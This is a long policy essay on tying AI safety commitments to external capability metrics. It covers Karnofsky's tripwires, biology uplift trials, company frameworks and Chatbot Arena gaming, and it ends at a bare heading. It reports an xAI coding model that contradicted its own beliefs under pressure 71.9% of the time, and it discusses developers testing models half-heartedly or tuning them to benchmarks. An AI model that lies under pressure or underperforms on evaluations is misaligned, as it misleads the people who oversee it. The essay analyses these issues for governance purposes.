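# Should AI Safety Commitments Be Triggered by Externally Published Capability Metrics?

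## What it means to tie a safety commitment to a published number

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a named safeguard must be in place once a named condition holds. In AI safety, the condition is usually a capability. If a model can do a particular dangerous thing, its developer must have protections of a stated strength. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company policies of this kind in late 2023, and other developers followed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes such commitments as a key part of AI companies' published safety frameworks.

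The developer usually decides when the condition holds, using tests that it picks and runs on its own model. The alternative is to tie the commitment to a number that another body publishes, such as a model's rank on a leaderboard, its score on a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks), or a capability index (a single score estimated statistically from results on many benchmarks). Central banks have tied promises about interest rates to the unemployment rate, and health authorities tied restrictions to infection figures during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is less clear that the method suits AI, where the capabilities being measured change quickly.

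### The novice and the weapon

Of the early writing on the idea, Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* describes it most fully. He wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, after working on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The paper works through one example in full, in which a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and so enable far more people to make them.

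Karnofsky calls the dangerous capability a tripwire and quantifies it in his notes. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice out of it. It must also store the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. In practice, Karnofsky writes, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

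Part of the appeal is political. People who expect such models next year can sign the same commitment as people who think they will never arrive, because the doubters expect it to require little more than some testing.

Ideally, researchers would test whether a model has reached the tripwire by giving novices the model and some basic equipment, asking them to make the weapon, and comparing them with a control group that had no AI. Nobody could run that experiment, if only because the participants would be making weapons. Karnofsky lists substitutes, which become easier to run as they become less realistic. Novices can attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps. A human expert can play a future AI adviser over chat, which shows where advice matters most and produces transcripts for building quick automated tests. The easiest substitute is to ask the model questions about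 biology and chemistry.

Question sets were the usual choice when Karnofsky wrote. Their designers deliberately make them easier than the tripwire task, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser, but a pass doesn't show that a model could do the tripwire task. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes aren't a strong argument that the risk is high.

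Realistic tests are slow, and their results can be ambiguous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 had leading AI models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Without guidance, they tried to culture cells, assemble DNA and produce a benign virus, tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group finished the core tasks, against five in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better at cell culture (69% against 55%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), said the overall result surprised many experts. In a survey taken for the study, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted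 success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. Anthropic complains that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Recruitment is also a burden. Researchers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable test teams for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of how much a model adds to what people can do with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

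Computer-based tests from about the same time produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI help were roughly four times as accurate on biology questions and tasks as novices without it. The two results are compatible, since answering a question about cell culture is a different skill from keeping cells alive. But for the same generation of models, a commitment tied to the computer-based tests could take effect well before one tied to laboratory tests.

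Because of this uncertainty, Karnofsky proposes a safety buffer, in which safeguards take effect when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

### The parts of a trigger

It helps to take a trigger apart, because arguments about external numbers often concern one part and leave the others alone.

| Part | What it settles | In Karnofsky's example |
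|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity measured | A novice's chance of success with the model's help |
| Publisher | Who measures and announces it | The developer at first, with outside auditors later |
| Level | The value that counts | For instance 10%, less a buffer |
| Action | What must follow | Secure deployment and storage, or neither |
| Standing down | When the action may end | Left open |

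The last row, a way to lift the commitment after it has been triggered, is easy to forget. It can be useful even though a finished model does not lose its knowledge of biology, because the alarm may turn out to be mistaken or the world may change around the model. Karnofsky points out, for example, that tight enough controls on materials such as synthetic DNA could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Some published numbers also fall for irrelevant reasons. A model drops down a leaderboard when a rival overtakes it, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

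When a model reaches the specified level, an automatic trigger requires a set action without further judgement, while a review threshold requires somebody to decide what to do. Anthropic used a review threshold when it tested Claude 3 in early 2024. It set a relatively low bar for its biology tests. If a model had passed, the company would have consulted experts and read the transcripts closely to establish whether the risk was real or the bar was too cautious. An automatic trigger leaves much less room for wishful thinking, but it also obliges people to act on a number that they may have good reason to distrust.

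An external publisher measures the indicator, publishes the result and has no obligations under the commitment. This is a stronger arrangement than an audit, because the publisher produces its own figure by its own method, whereas an auditor checks tests that the developer chose and ran.

### Why use somebody else's number

A developer that grades its own model has a financial incentive to grade it low, since a high grade may delay a product or require expensive safeguards. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls against the weaponisation of AI, warns that leading firms could define "security" as whatever protects their lead, and calls for evaluators who are independent of the companies and open about how they build their benchmarks.

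Self-grading can go wrong even when a developer acts in good faith. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk by METR's policy director, Painter (2025) described how company reports can slide between claims about what a model can do and claims about what it can't. A developer learns something about a model's limits if it makes its tests harder until the model fails, but it may have only explored what the model can do, which establishes no limit. A casual reader of the report will hardly notice the difference. Painter wanted many more outside researchers to check such work. He also said that companies often ask METR which tests could stand in for each tripwire, so even the choice of indicator was far from settled at that point.

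An external number can also give rival developers a common measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. In a simulated attack on a computer network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI's policy had a threshold for hacking ability, and the company judged that GPT-5.5 had crossed it and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold of that kind, so the stronger model triggered no commitment, whatever precautions the company chose to take. If both policies had referred to the same published result, the rule would have covered the stronger model too, and outsiders could have checked this themselves. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), published thresholds currently differ substantially between developers, and there is no reliable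 way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

The last argument concerns promises that become inconvenient. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the February 2026 version replaced it with public goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of broken trust. He also reports that Karnofsky advocated it, having come to think that the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. An outside number would have given limited protection here. It makes it harder for a company to decide quietly that the condition for acting was never met, but Anthropic mainly withdrew the promised action, and no publisher of benchmarks can hold a company to a voluntary promise.

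### Why it may not work

These commitments address specific dangers, but most numbers published by outsiders measure general capability. A model's average score across many benchmarks can rise because it has improved at mathematics and programming, even if it could teach a would-be poisoner nothing new. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that even biology benchmarks are an unreliable guide to what a novice can do in the lab. This objection is strongest against automatic triggers, since a general score may still be a good reason to run the specific tests.

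Outsiders also see less than the developer does, and often see it later. If a publisher tests only publicly available models, its number comes too late for the storage half of Karnofsky's example, because somebody could steal the weights as soon as they exist. Good measurement also depends on elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and further training. That takes skilled people, time and a degree of access that the developer may not grant. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises outside reviewers a nearly unredacted copy of its risk reports in certain circumstances, but reading the company's reasoning doesn't allow reviewers to measure the model themselves.

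Tests also saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Painter gave the example of AI research tasks that METR had designed to take a specialist eight hours. Models were already doing about as well on them as the specialists had done in their first two hours. He suggested that future conditions might have to rest on something other than test tasks, such as usage records or incident reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, concludes that policymakers need ways to change a threshold's value and to replace the metric. That is sensible, but it weakens the argument about inconvenient promises, because anyone who can replace a saturated metric can also replace one whose results are unwelcome.

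Finally, numbers encourage gaming, which means changing the indicator without changing what it is supposed to measure. Two laws from the 1970s describe the problem. They are about different things, although people often confuse them.

Goodhart's law comes from *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper that the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. In the usual wording, quoted in Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, a pattern that economists have found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by authorities who want to use it for control. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, remembers it as a jocular footnote to a real puzzle. Economists at the Bank had found a stable relationship between the amount of money in Britain, incomes and interest rates. The Bank relied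 on that finding when it argued for lifting direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. Much the same happened abroad, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Banks competed harder for deposits under the new rules, and in Goodhart's view this swelled the broad measure without anyone having to cheat.

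The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented Campbell's law in 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The law states that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator will face "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His clearest example came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. An outside evaluator discovered this, which Campbell took as a hint about what safeguards to build.

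Applied to AI, Goodhart's law implies that a benchmark score may stop tracking danger once developers train hard on the benchmark's contents. Campbell's law suggests that a developer facing costly safeguards will be tempted to make its model look weak, perhaps by testing it half-heartedly. The developer is also tempted to make its model look strong, because high scores are good advertising. An external publisher can keep its questions secret and calculate the scores itself, but this removes neither temptation.

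### False alarms and misses

A trigger can raise a false alarm, when the indicator crosses the level for a harmless model, or miss a dangerous model, when the indicator stays below the level. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 200 models are dangerous. A low level might catch 9 of them but also flag 38 of the 190 harmless models, so about four in five alarms would be false. A higher level might reduce the false alarms to 19 but catch only 6 of the dangerous models. Changing the level reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better indicator.

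A realistic trial can still fail to provide a reliable trigger. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, because so few people completed the core tasks. A trigger that required a significant result from that trial would have missed such an effect nearly two times in three.

The right threshold depends on what happens when it is crossed. Anthropic could set a low threshold for Claude 3 because crossing it would have taken up some experts' time. If crossing the threshold means withdrawing a product from sale, repeated false alarms will be expensive, and people may stop taking the threshold seriously.

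### Allowing for the lag

Timing adds a constraint of its own. The lag, L, is the time in months from the real change to the published number and from there to a working safeguard. Suppose the indicator doubles every d months, and call its value T at the moment it really reaches the trigger. After t months it has grown to T × 2^(t/d). The safeguard begins to work when t equals L, and by then the indicator stands at T × 2^(L/d). If that value is to be no higher than the dangerous level, D, then the trigger must satisfy

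T ≤ D / 2^(L/d).

Suppose an indicator doubles every six months, its figure is published three months late, and the safeguard takes nine months to build. L is then 12 months, and the indicator grows by a factor of 2^2, or four, in that time, so the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. The safeguard may also need a new law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has warned against waiting for a tripwire and only then spending perhaps 24 months on legislation. Those months would raise L to 36 and the growth factor to 64, so the trigger would have to be set below 2% of the dangerous level.

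The rule is sensitive to the pace of progress. If the doubling time in the example shortens from six months to three, the original 12-month lag calls for a factor of 16 instead of four, so a trigger set using the old doubling time is four times too high. The rule also needs an indicator for which doubling is meaningful, such as training computation. It doesn't work for a test score of 60%, which can't double because the maximum is 100%.

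Anthropic's 2023 policy, since replaced, made a similar allowance in computation instead of months. The company planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed to set its warning threshold a factor of six below the level that concerned it. At worst, a model could fall just below the threshold at one test and be almost four times above it at the next, leaving a margin of a factor of 1.5. That margin is small, but Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, which would keep its own model from growing while it worked on them. If a trigger is tied to the progress of the whole field, that progress continues during the work unless every developer pauses.

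A long lag therefore pushes the trigger down to levels where most alarms are likely to be false and an automatic, costly action is hard to defend. A low trigger can more reasonably set off preparation, such as hiring security staff or building filters for dangerous requests. Karnofsky counts such advance planning among the benefits of if-then commitments. Once a developer's safeguards are ready, L is little more than the delay in publishing the number.

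## Company safety policies that name benchmark scores

Most companies that train leading AI models describe the triggers for their safety commitments in words rather than benchmark scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers, nine of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model crosses Amazon's weapons threshold, for example, if it gives someone without expertise enough "material uplift" to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible and the understanding of these risks is still developing. METR singles out two exceptions, Magic and xAI, whose policies rely heavily on benchmark scores.

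### Magic's 50%

Magic is a small company that develops AI for programming. Its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy used LiveCodeBench, a public test of problems from programming competitions. If a Magic model scored above 50% at the end of a training run, the company had to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it released such a model or did much further development. If adequate tests weren't ready by then, Magic would halt development until they were. The tests would cover hacking, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and pay for their own upkeep, and possibly biological weapons. A bad enough result could also delay or pause development.

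The score was mainly a trigger for preparation, and its level seems best explained by comparison with competitors' models. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, scored 48.8% on problems from April to June of that year. By this reasoning, a company well behind the leaders adds little danger, so it can put off the expensive tests until it has nearly caught up.

Although the test was external, Magic ran it on its own unreleased models. It therefore didn't have to wait for anyone to publish a score, but outsiders couldn't see the result unless Magic chose to announce it. The 50% threshold was also imprecise. LiveCodeBench's makers keep adding problems so that models can't simply have memorised the answers, and a model's score depends on which months' problems it attempts, but the trigger, as METR quotes it, doesn't specify which months to use.

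Superfresh AI (2026), a site that reviews AI products, found in June 2026 that Magic's home page still linked to the policy but had no price list and no way to sign up. It is unclear whether any Magic model has reached 50%. Other companies' models passed that mark long ago, but this triggered nothing because only Magic had made the promise. AGI Clock (2026), which tracks benchmark records, gave the top score in June 2026 as 91.6%.

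### xAI's limits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began with something close to a capability trigger. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) listed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, and put "e.g. 15%" where the level would go. The average expert virologist scores 22.1%. The company intended to choose the real benchmarks and levels later.

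In the fuller framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August, the virology test was still there, along with three other public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, but none of them had a level. The company set two numerical conditions for deploying a model instead:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI built this test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and kept it internal.
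- The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicts it.

Both conditions concern how a model behaves, whereas Karnofsky's tripwire concerns what it can do. A developer can bring a model back under a behavioural limit by retraining it or adding filters. In effect, xAI was promising that certain safeguards would work before release, and its own staff would measure whether they did.

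A model exceeded the MASK limit six days after xAI introduced it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model. xAI had tested the final version before release, so a delay in getting the score doesn't explain why it released the model. The company said it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It also suggested that the high rate came partly from its own safety training, which taught the model to answer every question that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

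AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit contained no exception for coding models. Drew reported the breach a month later in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is if anything greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models do, which would make the exception backwards.

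AI Lab Watch also complained that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. If so, a rate of 71.9% was not very dangerous in itself, and 40% would not have been very reassuring. The site noted that xAI hadn't disclosed whether it met the 1-in-20 limit.

xAI's policy set no limit for the tests that measured dangerous capabilities more directly. With its safeguards removed, Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7% on the text questions of the virology test, which is above the expert average and nearly twice the 15% figure in the February draft. xAI reported that its existing Grok 4 model was stronger still. This was not a breach, because the 15% was only a placeholder and xAI may have meant it for models with their safeguards on. But xAI had dropped the number from its policy by the time its models were scoring well above it.

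Gallagher gives an honesty rate of 49% for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, but presumably means a dishonesty rate, since the article places the figure just below the limit. One would expect a result one point under the limit if xAI had trained towards it, but a single result can't establish that the company did so.

Both numerical limits remained in the 30 December version, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with a new Californian law. They lasted ten months in total, until a new framework took effect on 30 June 2026. In that framework, xAI (2026) no longer names MASK or any other test, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of all the evidence.

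### Levels taken from early 2024

A developer that is behind the leaders needs some way of noticing when it no longer is. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for such companies, with levels based on the leading models of early 2024. The company fills in a maximum score for each of several cheap public tests. METR leaves the maximums blank and prints reference scores beside them, including these:

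| What the test is for | Test | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | GPT-4o 85.7% |
| General capability | HumanEval, short programming tasks | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Weapons | BioLP-bench, finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Average expert 38.4%, GPT-4o 20% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

The maximum scores on the general tests should be somewhat below the best scores of early 2024. The maximums on tests related to particular dangers should be well below the scores of both the leading models and human experts. If a model reaches any maximum, or if the company has specially trained it on chemical or biological data, stricter measures take effect immediately. The company must then test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, and repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and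 at least every six months. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate for the model, it must stop frontier development.

To account for lag, a company that adopts the template also forecasts when its models will reach the levels, based on how scores rise with training computation. It reviews the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months.

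With a relative level, nobody has to work out which score corresponds to danger. Very large numbers of people used the leading models of early 2024, and no catastrophe followed, so a model that is weaker in every relevant respect is unlikely to cause one. Outsiders published many of the reference scores, and anyone can look them up. But a model can do badly on general exams and well on virology, so low general scores don't show that it is weaker in every relevant respect. METR added the condition about biological data for this reason.

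A level fixed in early 2024 also goes out of date. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 19.9% on BioLP-bench in August 2025, about the same as GPT-4o, although xAI let its model use tools such as search. A fast coding model that xAI considered low-risk would therefore have exceeded a maximum set well below GPT-4o's score. As more developers pass the old levels, the template's stricter measures become the norm.

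One remedy is to raise the threshold as the best models improve, but then a company whose models stay slightly behind the leader's never reaches it, however dangerous both companies' models become. Alongside the 50% trigger, Magic's policy had a clause of this type, under which the company would test any model that exceeded "the current frontier of coding performance" before releasing it publicly.

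G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a dangerous capability level if the model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have judged to be definitively below that level. This compromise is better than a rule based on rank because it compares the model with one that somebody has tested for the danger. It works only while evaluators keep finding that strong models are below the dangerous level. Anthropic has admitted that it can no longer argue strongly for low biological risk, which suggests that evaluators may no longer be finding this for frontier models.

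### When the developer is the judge

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and classified it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model to be rated that way. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must add safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys such a model.

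The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI left out the safeguards against misalignment. According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

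Everyone in this dispute accepts that the model reached the level, but they disagree about what the company then had to do. An outside body's hacking score could not have settled that disagreement. Settling it would have required clearer policy wording and someone with the authority to interpret that wording before the release. Gallagher points out that no body with this authority exists.

Another weakness of OpenAI's reading is that it makes the safeguards depend on a condition the company can't measure. The cautious approach is to treat such a condition as met. METR's template does this by requiring safeguards whenever a developer lacks reasonably strong evidence that the dangerous capability is absent.

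An incident at Google in the same month is a better argument for using external numbers. Google's policy calls for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". An update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had also run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the update had run on a new model from the start.

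If the policy had required a new evaluation after any gain of ten points on ARC-AGI-2, subtracting the old score from the new one would have shown whether one was due. Although the benchmark consists of abstract puzzles, a 53-point gain is good evidence that the old safety test results no longer apply to the product.

### Anthropic gives up the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attached severe consequences to its capability thresholds. For example, a model needed stronger safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't introduce those safeguards immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those also failed, it had to replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security.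 It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

Version 3.0 dropped the core commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky explained that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors carried on. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

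Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. They argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher concludes that if companies write their own rules, they will converge on the weakest ones. The article also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate and much less detailed document to satisfy the Californian law, so the detailed promises were never legally binding. It proposes that independent bodies write the standards under government oversight, as they already do in American accounting.

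Defenders of the companies reasonably reply that a rigid promise made in 2023 may be a bad one by 2026, and that replacing it openly is more honest than keeping it and distorting the test results. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has defended the Californian law's lack of prescribed standards, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. The commitments are also not empty, since OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High when a lower rating would have avoided the dispute.

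Karnofsky's point about pressure can support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic reduced the pressure by making the consequences of crossing the threshold less severe, but it could also have done so by letting an outside party measure capabilities. Kaplan's objection is harder to answer, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors no matter who publishes the score. Answering it would require a trigger that applies to several developers at once, such as the common limits on capability that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed.

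### Commitments that nobody made

Some people who think developers keep shifting their safety thresholds have proposed retroactive if-then commitments. They would hold developers to what a careful person would have written several years ago, as if developers had promised it. In 2020, such a person might have called for a pause if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close. Supporters of the proposal therefore think developers should pause, at least until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They include borderline cases because they think developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

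The exercise helps guard against getting used to things that would once have alarmed everyone. But it is seriously flawed as an argument for a pause, because its authors choose the conditions after seeing the results. An opponent of a pause could just as easily choose conditions that models haven't met.

Early fears about a benchmark score can also be mistaken. A score of 86% on MMLU would have astonished most researchers in 2020, and a careful person might well have made it a reason to stop. METR's template now uses roughly that score as a reference point for models that probably pose no catastrophic risk.

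The commitments companies wrote are a fairer test of the charge that companies cross thresholds and then redefine them. Magic's threshold still stands, and there is no sign that the company has reached it. OpenAI applied its threshold as written and then argued about the consequence. Anthropic mainly removed the consequence attached to its threshold. Only xAI clearly fits the charge, though it first explained away the breach and deleted the threshold later.

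A company can have legitimate reasons to change a benchmark threshold, since tests saturate and better ones appear. But it matters a good deal whether the change comes before or after a model crosses the threshold, and a published number makes that easy to check. xAI's model exceeded the company's MASK limit in August 2025, and xAI removed the limit in June 2026.

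## The Chatbot Arena leaderboard and how scores are gamed

Magic and xAI used outsiders' benchmarks but ran the tests themselves. Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard for AI models, is closer to a true external publisher and ranks models by public vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and a company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. Arena sets no safety threshold, and a top rank doesn't require anyone to add safeguards. But a high rank is valuable publicity, so the leaderboard shows how developers treat an external score when money depends on it.

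### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, or votes for a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. The models' reputations therefore can't sway the vote, and because visitors write their own prompts, there is no fixed list of questions to leak.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns these votes into ratings. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that can rank competitors even if some of them have never met. Each AI model gets a strength, ξ, and the probability that model A beats model B is

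P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, and the site rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead should beat the weaker model about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change any predictions. A trigger set at 1,500 points would therefore mean little by itself. The trigger would have to be a lead over a named older model, and that model would have to stay in the voting.

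Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before its score appears. The leaderboard lists only models that are publicly available or will be within two weeks. The public score therefore appears around the time of release or later, but a developer can learn its model's score earlier by testing the model on the site under an anonymous label.

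### The best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known critique of the leaderboard, is mainly about those anonymous tests. It analyses records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site in early 2025 to find out who was testing models privately. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

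"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A developer could compare the private scores and release only the variant that did best.

Even if Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, their scores would have differed by chance, because each was based on a limited number of votes. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant should score about two standard errors above its true rating. After 1,000 votes between evenly matched models, with no ties, the standard error is about 11 points, so the top variant would gain about 22 points by luck.

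Even a small difference in score can be worth several places on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models fell between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals and differed only by noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise.

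Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. If the variants' true ratings also had a standard deviation of 11 points, the winner would score about 31 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead would be genuine. LMArena defends private testing on the ground that it helps developers find their best model.

The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena calls the simulation's spread arbitrary and puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible. The bias shrinks as new votes come in. If a model gets as many votes after release as it did in the private test,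 the expected bias in its combined score falls by half.

Data may be a more lasting advantage. A developer that serves its model through its own API can collect every prompt that Arena's visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

To measure how Arena data affects scores, they trained three copies of a small model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against a Llama model of similar size, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general exam-style test, fell slightly, which suggests that the copies had mostly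 learned what does well on Arena.

LMArena replied that an automatic judge and 500 fixed prompts can't show what would happen with human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but some gain is likely because visitors repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

The mix of prompts also changes over longer periods, which causes measurement drift. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. A retired model keeps a rating based on the old mix. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to argue that people now judge models by higher standards. Higher standards should affect ratings less than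 they would affect an absolute score, since the same voter judges both models in a contest.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. If a developer tests a model privately and then releases it, the score counts as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. The site also keeps a public list of retired models, and it reports the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, which would be a better basis for a trigger than a single rank. But Arena hasn't adopted the critics' two main demands, a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time. Developers may still test as many variants as the system can handle and withdraw any of them.

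Arena also makes money from the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $100 million from a service that sells detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other businesses. If an expensive safeguard depended on Arena's scores, Arena's own customers would have to pay for it. The revenue doesn't show that the rankings are biased.

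### Llama 4 Maverick

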